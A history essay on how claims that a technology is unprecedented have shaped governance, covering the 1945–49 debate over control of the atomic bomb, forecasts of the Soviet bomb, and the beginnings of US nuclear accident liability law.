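# How claims that a technology is unprecedented have shaped governance decisions

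## What it means to call a technology unprecedented

A novelty claim is a statement that a technology has no precedent good enough to guide decisions about it. Scientists, officials, companies and protesters have made such claims about atomic weapons, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the internet and nanotechnology, and governments have acted on some of them. President Harry Truman made one in a message to Congress on October 3, 1945 (published by the Truman Library), about two months after the atomic bombing of Japan. He asked for a new commission with control over every source of atomic energy in the United States. He conceded that this might seem "drastic and far reaching", but defended it by saying that the discovery involved forces "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts".

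A statement like that changes how lawmakers approach a new product. They usually begin by asking what it resembles. If it resembles a drug, the drug agency regulates it, drawing on decades of rules and court decisions, and anyone who wants different treatment has to explain why. Once lawmakers accept that it resembles nothing, they no longer start from the old rules or the experience behind them. Somebody has to write new rules and guess at their effects without a record to check against. Truman did not go quite that far. In the same message, he told Congress that the new commission should rely on existing institutions wherever it could.

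### Size, mechanism and governance

"Unprecedented" can mean at least three things, and Truman meant all of them. He made a claim about size, that the effects are far larger or faster than any before, when he wrote that atomic knowledge might prove more revolutionary than the wheel, the use of metals or the steam engine. His remark about forces outside the usual concepts is a claim about mechanism, that the technology works, or causes harm, in a way nothing earlier did. His statement that atomic energy was too revolutionary for "the framework of old ideas" in international relations is a claim about governance, that existing laws and institutions cannot cope and society needs new ones.

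Speakers easily shift between claims that a technology is unprecedented in the size of its effects, in its mechanism, and in the problems it poses for governance, but each claim needs different evidence. Claims about size rest on measurements and forecasts, and they depend on comparison more than they seem to. Truman could rank atomic energy above the wheel only by treating both as inventions that reshape society. Whether a mechanism is new is a scientific question. Whether the governance problems are new depends on what agencies and courts can do, which a physicist may know very little about.

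A technology can have effects of unprecedented size without posing a new problem for governance. Suppose a chemist discovers a cement additive that cuts the cost of a house by four fifths. Within ten years builders put up more homes than in the previous hundred, land prices collapse in some cities, and most bricklayers lose their living. No building material has ever had effects so large or so fast, but an inspector can still load the new walls until they crack, just as she tests the old ones. The planning office can still refuse permission for another tower, and a court can still make the builder pay when a roof comes down. The city needs more inspectors, but it can hire them under existing law. Size would become a problem for governance if applications arrived so fast that no inspector could keep up, but somebody would have to show that this had happened, and the number of houses alone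 would not be enough to show it.

The reverse can happen too. A firm might sell a few hundred bricks containing living bacteria that seal cracks as they form. If building inspectors have no power over organisms and the biosafety agency has none over walls, the claim about governance is true of these bricks, even though the market is tiny and hardly anyone has heard of them.

### Analogy and reference class

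An analogy compares a new case with an earlier one to infer something about the new one. In the usual form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two things share known features, the familiar one has a further feature, and so the unfamiliar one plausibly has it too. Benjamin Franklin reasoned this way in 1749. He listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that metal points attract the fluid, and inferred that they would probably attract lightning. An analogy never guarantees its conclusion, so he was right to then call for an experiment.

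Judges use the same form of argument, and their cases show how a difference can defeat it. In 1932 the British House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair brought down a lift. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the resemblance did not matter because the duty depended on the injured person having had no chance to inspect.

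The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that, in general, an analogy supports an inference only if the shared features are causally connected to the inferred feature and the known differences leave that connection intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the causal requirement is probably too strict, since Franklin relied on a long list of correlations and had no causal theory. But the requirement explains why a claim about mechanism is the most direct way to attack an analogy. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the patterns of a vibrating fork. They abandoned the comparison after quantum theory showed that the light has an entirely different explanation. A difference in size undermines an analogy in this way only if the causal connection depends on scale.

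Philosophers have found no formula for weighing similarities against differences, because some of each are irrelevant. Counting the ways in which a technology is new therefore cannot settle whether it has a precedent, since that depends on what the precedent is for. The atomic bomb, for example, might have no precedent as a weapon but several as a secret that a government hopes to keep. Calling a technology unprecedented without qualification is also a logically very strong claim, because it implies that every earlier case, including those the speaker has never considered, differs from it in some way that matters.

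People are not very good at finding the earlier cases, either. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a match between systems of relations, whether or not the things related look alike, and reviews evidence that people tend to recall cases that look similar. In a 2015 experiment, researchers asked participants to argue for a position using an analogy. The scenarios had the same structure as the plots of popular films the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants drew on the film, compared with 30% when only the structure matched. Experts do better within their own field. A physicist's sincere report that nothing comparable comes to mind is therefore decent evidence that physics has no precedent, but rather weak evidence that law has none.

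A reference class is a group of past cases whose known outcomes provide a starting estimate for a new case. It requires a fair number of cases and an accurate record of how they ended, but unlike a single analogy, it does not require a close match with any one of them. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes the procedure that Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended to planners in 2003: choose a class of comparable past projects, find the spread of their outcomes, and place the new project at a suitable point in that spread before turning to the details. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a stranger's height. The guess should start from the average for women in her city, then rise on learning that her son plays center for his school's basketball team.

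Kahneman had learned the value of comparing a project with similar ones from a failure of his own, which he recounts in a passage reproduced in the post *Kahneman's planning anecdote*. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making. About a year in, he asked each member to write down how many months a complete draft would take. A colleague then compared the team with others and made a much grimmer forecast, which proved strikingly accurate. Kahneman called that accuracy a fluke, but he defended the method because a properly chosen class of similar projects shows roughly where the answer lies.

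It can be hard to choose the proper reference class. In 1945 an analyst could have put atomic energy in a class of new weapons, new fuels or state monopolies, and each would have suggested a different future. But a reference class can remain useful even when a claim about mechanism rules out every individual analogy, because it relies on how past cases turned out rather than how they worked. Defenders of novelty can answer that a new mechanism would make past outcomes a poor guide. That objection is strong when the outcome depends on the mechanism, as blast damage does, but much weaker when it depends on how legislatures and companies behave. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes advice from the American Planning Association that recommends reference class forecasting for non-routine projects in particular.

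People's sense that a technology is unprecedented is also weak evidence that it is, though any particular claim may be true. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo reported that decision makers have a "strong tendency to consider problems as unique" and so neglect the statistics of the past. They argued that this habit makes people both too cautious about individual risks and too optimistic about plans. If people see even a school curriculum as one of a kind, they will surely see a new technology that way.

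### Who makes the claim, and what they may gain

Claims that a technology is unprecedented often come from the people who know it best, and they usually have an interest in how the claim is received, which is a reason to check it but not to reject it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) treats the letter as the model for later warnings about technology. The letter asked for permanent contact between the government and the physicists and for faster experimental work, and it eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb. The physicists stood to gain funding, but they were also right about the underlying physics,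 although the German effort they feared never amounted to much.

Calling a technology unprecedented can also give its developers authority. In *An elemental force*, the historian Gabrielle Hecht (2012) observes that nuclear scientists and engineers enjoyed more prestige, power and money than colleagues in "conventional" fields. Opponents of nuclear technology stressed the unprecedented dangers of radiation, a claim that supports calls for a halt. Companies may use claims of novelty to seek an exemption from existing rules. In the 1990s, enthusiasm for the World Wide Web as a new kind of medium helped to produce laws that, according to *Technology and Society*, gave web businesses "a free pass" from taxes and liability.

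Whether a commodity is called exceptional can affect its price. Hamani Diori, the first president of Niger, argued in 1974 that his country's uranium was not an ordinary good, because it made France a nuclear power, and that France should pay accordingly. The French delegation replied that uranium was a commodity like any other and that the market should set its price. Wellerstein (2012), in *Nuclear Others*, a review of Hecht's book on African uranium, adds that President Omar Bongo of Gabon also called uranium ordinary, but wanted the producers to set its price, as oil producers had begun to do. Diori and Bongo both wanted more control over the price, so the same interest can lead one party to claim novelty and another to deny it.

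### Nuclear exceptionalism and rupture-talk

Hecht calls the insistence that nuclear things differ in essence from ordinary things "nuclear exceptionalism". The term covers more than speeches. Hecht (2009) explains in *Africa and the Nuclear World* that governments built the idea into separate atomic energy agencies with their own financing and accountability, and scientists built it into health physics, a discipline that sets radiation apart from other hazards. The opposite claim is that nuclear things are banal. People still argue over whether a reactor is an exceptionally dangerous way to make electricity or, in a phrase that Wellerstein repeats, "essentially a giant tea-kettle". Wellerstein judges that exceptionalism has usually won, and that the claim of banality has gained acceptance only under heavy political or economic pressure.

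Hecht's companion term is "rupture-talk", which she used in the title of a 2002 article. *Cyberspace, the social graph and new media rupture-talk* (Stevenson, 2014) applies the term to the web and defines it as speculative, far-reaching accounts of a technology's significance and purpose. Hecht's 2009 article describes the nuclear version, in which people claimed that because fission broke apart the building blocks of nature, it also marked a break in history, which they named the nuclear age. Stevenson treats such talk as part of what is going on, since designers and companies organize their work around the vision, whereas critics often treat it as hype that hides what is really going on. In Stevenson's account, the talk also has a long history that links each supposed break to earlier ones.

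Hecht argues that people draw and redraw the boundary of what counts as "nuclear", though she is explicit that radiation exists however they label it. In 1957 South Africa won a seat on the board of the new International Atomic Energy Agency because of its uranium production. About a decade later it lobbied to have uranium mines left out of the agency's definition of a nuclear facility, so that producers could sell their uranium without inspections. The agency's 1968 rules on safeguards left them out. In 1995 a US government report listed Gabon, Niger and Namibia as having no "nuclear activities", although the three countries mined over a quarter of the world's uranium that year. A claim that the bomb is unprecedented may therefore be sound without settling which mines, materials and workers come under the special rules that follow from it.

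### Four questions for every case

Histories as different as those of the atomic bomb and the modified soybean can be compared only by asking the same questions about each. Was the claim about size, mechanism or governance? What did governments or scientists decide because of it? Were predictions based on comparisons available at the time more or less accurate than those of people who refused to compare? How hard was the decision to reverse?

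The uranium mines of the American Southwest are a useful test case, partly because officials there denied that anything was new. From 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission rewarded prospectors for finding ore and was the only legal buyer. When its own scientists began to worry about the miners' exposure to radiation, the commission answered that uranium mines fell under the ordinary jurisdiction of state and federal agencies. Hecht notes that none of those agencies had enough expertise or authority to enforce a standard. It is harder to say whether the commission acted because of this claim. Wellerstein writes that it put off regulating radon, the radioactive gas that uranium ore gives off, until domestic mines had met perceived national security needs. If so, the claim about jurisdiction may have been more an excuse for the delay than the reason for it.

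The record on foresight is clearer. Studies from the early twentieth century had found high rates of lung cancer among Czech miners of radium and uranium, and in 1963 Duncan Holaday of the US Public Health Service reminded an international conference that researchers had known the effects of radon long before the discovery of fission. Anyone who reasoned from the Czech mines would have expected roughly what followed, when dozens of former miners died of lung cancer and other diseases. The government was slow to reverse course. A national exposure standard passed in 1967 but took several more years to become enforceable, and the miners had no compensation law until 1990. The useful precedent predated the nuclear age, and it could have protected the miners whether or not anyone called their work nuclear.

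Only comparisons that people made, or could have looked up, at the time count toward foresight, because an analyst with hindsight can nearly always find an analogy that would have given the right answer. Reversibility matters because a mistake does more harm when it is hard to undo. A committee can loosen its own guidelines within a year or two, but changing a treaty requires the consent of every party, and an industry that has invested under a special rule will fight to keep it.

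The method relies on six cases, from the bomb to nanotechnology, which are too few for statistics and are well known because they had consequences. Warnings about new technology have become so common since 1945 that, according to Technology and Society, people risk growing numb to them. A warning that officials ignored, about an invention that failed, leaves no statute for historians to find, so the famous cases probably overstate how often claims of novelty influence government decisions. The surviving documents are also uneven. Wellerstein calls the United States vastly overrepresented in nuclear history, in part because its agencies kept so many copies of their papers and later declassified so much, while the South African authorities destroyed their records at the end of apartheid.

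Outcomes also have several causes. If no accident happens after a government adopts a strict rule, the rule may have prevented one, the danger may always have been small, or everyone may have been lucky. Comparing two governments that treated the same technology differently helps a little in deciding between these explanations, although the two countries will have differed in other ways too.

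## The atomic bomb and its control, 1945 to 1949

On October 3, 1945, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Truman told Congress in a message that atomic energy was too revolutionary for old ideas. In 1946 his government acted on this claim by creating a state monopoly over atomic energy at home and proposing an international monopoly abroad. Meanwhile, officials had to guess when the Soviet Union would build its own bomb, and most predicted a date several years too late.

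### The precedent that Stimson rejected

Truman's message closely follows a memorandum that his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had sent him three weeks earlier. The *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) called the bomb a first step in a control over nature "too revolutionary and dangerous to fit into the old concepts". Truman's message repeats much of its wording, including a remark about no longer relying on "the slow progress of time".

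Stimson thought the bomb was too different from earlier weapons to be handled as the United States had handled poison gas. If it were only a more devastating weapon, he wrote, the country could follow its old custom of keeping the secret, staying ahead and trusting international caution to prevent its use. He wanted the United States, after consulting Britain, to approach the Soviet Union directly and offer to stop making bombs and lock away the ones it had if the British and the Soviets agreed to do the same. He warned that the Soviets would not take a conference of many small nations seriously. His deputy, Robert Patterson, endorsed the proposal after a cabinet meeting on September 21, in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*.

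Truman used the same language but proposed a different policy. He told Congress that he would talk first with Britain and Canada and only then with other nations, and that the talks would not cover how to make the bomb. Both men agreed that the bomb fitted no existing concept. That premise ruled out the old custom but did not determine what should replace it, and they drew up different plans.

### A monopoly at home

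Congress passed the domestic law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1. In its opening section, Congress conceded that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that any law on the subject would need revision "from time to time". The act created an Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent, and gave it control over every step from the uranium mine to the bomb.

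The controls were stricter for fissionable material than for ore. A private company could still mine uranium, but it needed a license to sell or ship the mined ore, and the government reserved all uranium in public land for itself. The commission owned all "fissionable material", which meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope that splits most readily, and anything else the commission judged capable of a large chain reaction. Its ownership extended to any such material made in the future, and it paid compensation to those who lost theirs. The commission also owned every plant that could produce fissionable material, except for research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could run the government's plants under contract.

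Anyone who wanted to use atomic energy outside research or medicine needed another license. Before issuing one, the commission had to report to Congress on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. It could not license any activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so this clause kept private companies from owning nuclear power stations, however safely they might have run them.

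Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, with compensation for existing patent holders. Inventors in the field had to send the commission a full description of their inventions within sixty days. Patents on peaceful uses were still allowed, but the commission could declare one "affected with the public interest". Any license holder could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could order them to stop.

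The law also took an unusual approach to secrecy. Ordinarily, a military document became secret when an official decided it needed protection, but the law made atomic information secret by default. "Restricted data" covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, and the restriction lifted only if the commission decided that publication would do no harm. The definition included data that the government had not produced and did not even know about, so a professor who independently worked out a better way of separating uranium isotopes would have held restricted data immediately. Anyone who passed such data on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

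Congress also forbade any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until it had declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The first country this hurt was Britain, an ally. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, recounts that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that their countries would collaborate, and the British expected this to continue after the war. Truman had already begun to read these agreements narrowly. Once the act passed, honoring them as Britain understood them would have been illegal.

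Truman had asked in the same message that the commission "interfere as little as possible with private research and private enterprise" and that it take over the government's plants, ore deposits and stockpiles and control all production. Congress could not fully satisfy both requests. It tried to protect research by requiring no license for it and directing the commission to distribute enough material for widespread independent work. It protected industry less. Wu calls the law "an unprecedented intrusion of the Federal Government into private enterprise", which seems right about ownership. The administrative arrangements were much more familiar. Congress used staggered five-year terms for the commissioners, the usual system of licenses, an 1888 condemnation statute for taking property, and judicial review under a general law on administrative procedure that it had passed six weeks earlier.

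The government would have owned most of the atomic industry in 1946 even if nobody had claimed the technology was unprecedented, because it had built the large plants in Tennessee and Washington State during the war. Truman gave a practical reason for haste, which was that skilled staff were leaving because they did not know what would happen to the project. In Wu's account, the fiercest public argument over the bill was about how much power the military should have. The claim that atomic energy was unprecedented does more to explain why Congress extended the government's monopoly to cover future material and ideas.

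Some of those extensions were harder to reverse than others. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let companies own reactors under license, loosened the patent rules and allowed more sharing with friendly governments. The government kept ownership of fissionable material for another ten years. The restricted data rule is still in force, although Congress predicted eight decades ago that the whole law would need revising.

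### Why inspection would fail

The first formal step toward international control was a declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada in November 1945. The three governments said that atomic weapons were a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", that no adequate military defense against them was possible, and that no nation could keep a monopoly. The Soviet Union agreed the next month to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American position came from a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The group included the president of a telephone company, a vice president of General Electric and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They worked for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. The committee released their plan in March 1946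 as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) and called it "a place to begin".

The consultants, like most people, first thought that nations should outlaw the bomb and let inspectors check compliance. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as it became known, describes how the facts drove them away from this position "day after day". The main reason was that producing atomic energy for power and for bombs involves mostly the same steps. A country that promised not to build bombs could still mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors that made plutonium. Its neighbors would have only its word that it would stop there, and they knew that a surprise atomic attack could be devastating.

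According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, inspectors could replace trust only by watching every stage on every route from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. One plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, keep track of where scientists and probably students were working, and pry into industrial secrets, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and without them the inspectorate would fall behind the technology and be unable to search for processes it did not know about.

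Rivalry made these problems worse, because as long as nations competed to develop atomic energy, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first. The consultants judged the forces behind this rivalry to be far more powerful than those behind the existing competition for oil. In making this comparison, they treated the atomic problem as a more severe case of a familiar one.

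*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations could do other research and run safer reactors under its license. Under a mere ban on bombs, an inspector who found a uranium mine would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the ore. If only the authority could legally mine uranium, any other mine would be what the report called a "red light", whatever its owner's intentions. The authority would also have to develop the technology as well as police it, because otherwise it could not attract able staff or recognize new dangers. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no nation could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on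 its own soil.

The consultants gave specific reasons why inspection, the best existing tool, would fail at this task. That was a much better argument for new institutions than a description of the bomb's power would have been. But they also believed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nations could burn it in power stations but not use it in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for lessons about AI, point out that this is not technically possible. The line between safe and dangerous activities was therefore less secure than the plan required.

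*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is also weaker where it defends its plan against the charge of being unrealistic. It says that the plan might seem "too much beyond human experience", but that the atomic bomb was too. A weapon beyond human experience may need a new kind of institution, but its novelty doesn't show that a particular institution will work or that governments will agree to it. A few paragraphs later the report is more modest, and expects existing business and government institutions to offer "a wealth of guidance" in setting up the authority.

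### Baruch's terms and the end of the talks

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on putting his own views into the proposal. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to keep working under him, partly to remain free to criticize. One of his aides complained that scientists brought the inflexibility of their trade into politics.

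The plan Baruch presented on June 14, 1946, kept an international authority but changed its terms. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to stop the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to block it. He returned much of the mining and refining to private industry and required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviets would have had to reveal their secrets early, while the Americans could still have walked away having given up very little.

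Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed that all parties ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain intact. The two plans differed on whether control or disarmament should come first. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their territory while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs while committees were still discussing a system of control.

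*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that the sequence of steps might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan could work, so diplomats should settle the sequence later. The consultants had concentrated on designing an international authority, which was the unfamiliar part of the problem. The talks broke down over who had to disarm first and who would enforce the agreement, issues that any arms negotiator of the 1920s would have recognized.

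On December 31, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission sent the Security Council a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten of the commission's twelve members had approved it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The approval had little effect without Soviet agreement. The commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949.

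Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined". Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. If they are right, even a perfectly fair sequence of steps would probably have failed. Wu puts more weight on American mistakes, especially too much reliance on a technical plan and too little attention to what the Soviets needed from an agreement. She also suggests that the new secrecy law, which Congress passed six weeks into the talks, may have made other countries doubt that the United States would ever share what it knew. Rapid demobilization gave the United States more reason to keep the bomb, since the Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946 and atomic weapons were left as a substitute for troops.

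### The aviation plans

Wu describes Baruch's proposal as the first attempt by diplomats to set up a worldwide system for controlling a scientific discovery. The mistake was understandable in 1972, when few people remembered the earlier attempts. In *Technological Internationalism* (2021), Waqar Zaidi describes proposals from around the time of the 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva under which nations could have kept light aircraft but would have handed their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations. The League would have run its own airline and used its own air force to enforce international law.

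The reasoning behind international control of aviation was close to that behind atomic control in 1946. Aircraft could carry trade or bombs, and a ban would have sacrificed the benefits, so supporters proposed that an international body of experts should own the dangerous machines. After the League of Nations failed, British and American internationalists revived the idea during the Second World War. It entered Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, although the UN never formed an air force. After August 1945, much the same movement turned to atomic energy. According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, internationalists argued in 1925, 1935 and 1945 that a revolutionary invention required revolutionary new expertise.

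Looking back on the plan in lectures at Princeton in 1963, Lilienthal said that "our obsession with the Atom drove us to seek a Grand Solution". He and his colleagues had assumed that because the bomb was a radical departure in physics, it called for an equally radical departure in human affairs. Lilienthal was describing, from experience, how a claim about a technology's power can turn into a claim about governance. But Zaidi notes that the proposals were more varied than Lilienthal remembered, and that party politics, lobbying and the state of the aviation and atomic industries all shaped them. People had also wanted a similar solution for airplanes twenty years earlier, so the novelty of the bomb cannot fully explain why they wanted one in 1946, although the bomb did bring the idea a much larger audience.

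Remembering the aviation plans would probably have improved the forecast. Supporters of atomic control had inherited the design of those plans but seem to have paid less attention to how they had turned out. After some twenty years of campaigning, no international body owned a single squadron. An official who compared the atomic plan with that record in March 1946 would have started with a low estimate of its chances. He would have had only one precedent, hardly enough for a reference class, and he could have pointed to some real differences. A catastrophic war had just ended, the United Nations was new, eminent scientists were campaigning for control, and the country with the monopoly was offering to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe use several of these conditions to explain why so radical a plan became American policy, but none of the conditions gave Stalin much reason to accept it.

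Whether remembering would have changed the result is much less clear. It might have led the Americans to propose something smaller, such as the direct bargain Stimson had wanted, but no one can show that the Soviets would have accepted that either.

The precedent that Stimson dismissed, poison gas, was a rather better guide. Someone who expected atomic weapons to follow the same course would have predicted secrecy, national stockpiles and caution about use, and no country has used an atomic bomb in war since August 1945. They would not have foreseen the arms race, in which the number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The caution could also have failed in any of several crises.

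### Guessing the date of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and Truman announced it on September 23. We can check earlier predictions of when the Soviets would have a bomb against the August date. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects predictions by generals, scientists and politicians. Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) covers the Office of Reports and Estimates, which did the CIA's analysis. The table gives the main forecasts from both.

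| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 28, 1945 | General Leslie Groves, to the War Department | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
| October 9, 1945 | Groves, to the House | Five to twenty years | 1950 to 1965 |
| October 18, 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Six years | 1951 |
| November 29, 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | Fifteen to twenty years if in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
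| December 10, 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
| 1946 | Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | Five years | 1951 |
| October 31, 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950 to 1953 |
| May 1, 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least four years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| September 20, 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

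Almost everyone expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. The estimates by Szilard, Seitz and Bethe were about two years too late, the CIA's probable date was nearly four years too late, and Groves's last estimate was more than ten years too late. Vandenberg's first guess was too early, but within months he had changed it to five years, as many others estimated. On August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA repeated its forecast that the bomb would come in 1953.

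Groves's record is surprising because he had run the Manhattan Project and knew more about building a bomb than anyone else in the table. Gordin attributes his record partly to that knowledge. Groves was an engineer who had also built the Pentagon, and he thought the real secret of the bomb was the enormous industry behind it. He did not believe that Soviet engineers could create such an industry in a ruined economy. He also knew that an Anglo-American trust had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium. The physicists saw the industrial problem as less of an obstacle, and many of them had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and thought them capable of solving the scientific one.

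Yet the physicists were right partly for the wrong reasons. Gordin points out that Groves had correctly identified the obstacles. The shortage of uranium, the damaged factories and the needs of civilians slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves failed to consider how far Stalin could go to overcome them. Stalin could starve the civilian economy, strip factories from Eastern Europe, send prospectors across Central Asia and put the whole program under the security police, without worrying about unrest. State terror could speed up nearly everything except the physics, so a forecast based mainly on the physics came closest.

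Several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project also helped the Soviets, and hardly any forecaster allowed for this. Groves knew more about the spying than the other forecasters but seems to have ignored it, and the CIA's analysts still believed in 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from it.

The uranium monopoly handicapped the Soviets, but it was a weak basis for forecasting when they would build a bomb. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that uranium is too abundant in low-grade ore for anyone to control it for long. He adds that, according to the head of the Soviet project, uranium captured in Germany brought forward the project's first plutonium reactor by about a year. American analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, so they did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

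The analysts did have a good clue about the Soviet program. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. Steury writes that such a quantity could have had no other purpose. The analysts worked out that this implied two large plutonium reactors. But they relied on old surveys of Soviet ore, which showed too little to supply the reactors, and concluded that the program must be going badly.

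Steury also criticizes the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, but it was almost exactly right about the pace of the Soviet project. In June 1947 the analysts assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had just reached the point the Americans had reached in December 1942, when the first reactor ran in Chicago. The Americans had needed about 31 months from there to their first test, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946, six months earlier than they assumed, and the test came 32 months later. The analysts went wrong by treating January 1950 as an extreme and then adding three years, mostly because of the uranium. The close match between the American and Soviet timetables was partly luck, since the Soviets had worse ore than the Americans but also had stolen designs and the knowledge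 that a bomb would work.

No forecaster in the table declined to give a date on the ground that the bomb had no precedent. Groves drew on his experience of large construction projects, the CIA's analysts drew on the American program, and Seitz and Bethe worked from a list of what a country would need, including scientific talent and uranium. In 1945 forecasters had only two completed cases to learn from, the American success and the German failure, and these supported opposite conclusions.

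Gordin puts more weight on the vagueness of forecasts about a Soviet bomb. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, testing a device or holding a stockpile, and most forecasters did not say which they meant. Their agreement on five years was less reassuring than it looked because they had reached that number by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Institutional interests also influenced the forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb early, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it late. Secrecy kept each group from checking its figures against what the others knew.

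The mistaken dates also affected what the Americans thought they were giving up. Lilienthal's consultants expected the country's position to change profoundly within "five to twenty years", and they took care to show that it would keep an advantage throughout the transition. Baruch then guarded the monopoly even more closely. When he spoke to the United Nations, the monopoly had just over three years left. If he had known that, he might have asked for less, although other officials would surely have wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted. Stimson had told Truman that it mattered little whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty, as long as they were willing partners by the time they succeeded. The Soviets took four years, and the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in November 1952.

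## Civil nuclear power and the limit on accident liability

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave electricity companies the right to own reactors, which they had asked for, but few hurried to build. Reactors would cost more to run than coal plants for years, and nobody knew who would compensate the neighbors after a serious accident. Companies normally cover that risk with liability insurance, and insurers set premiums from the record of past accidents. Private reactors had no record because none had been built. The government had run its own reactors since 1942 with few accidents, but mostly at remote sites and without buying insurance.

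Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act. Private insurers would cover the first part of the damage from an accident, the government would cover much more, and nobody would owe anything beyond a fixed total. Congress meant the arrangement for new reactors to last ten years, but it now runs until the end of 2065.

### What the insurers said and what they borrowed

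In early 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records and visit its plants. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes their June report, in which they wrote that the potential for catastrophe, although remote, was "more serious than anything" known in industry. They made this claim only about the scale of a possible accident. They thought that insurers could probably cover damage to the machinery much as they covered boilers, and they worried most about the harm an accident might do to people and property outside the plant. According to *Basic Framework of Nuclear Insurance* (Paulding, 1967), they concluded that nuclear hazards were insurable and that the difficulty was the extraordinary amount of cover companies wanted.

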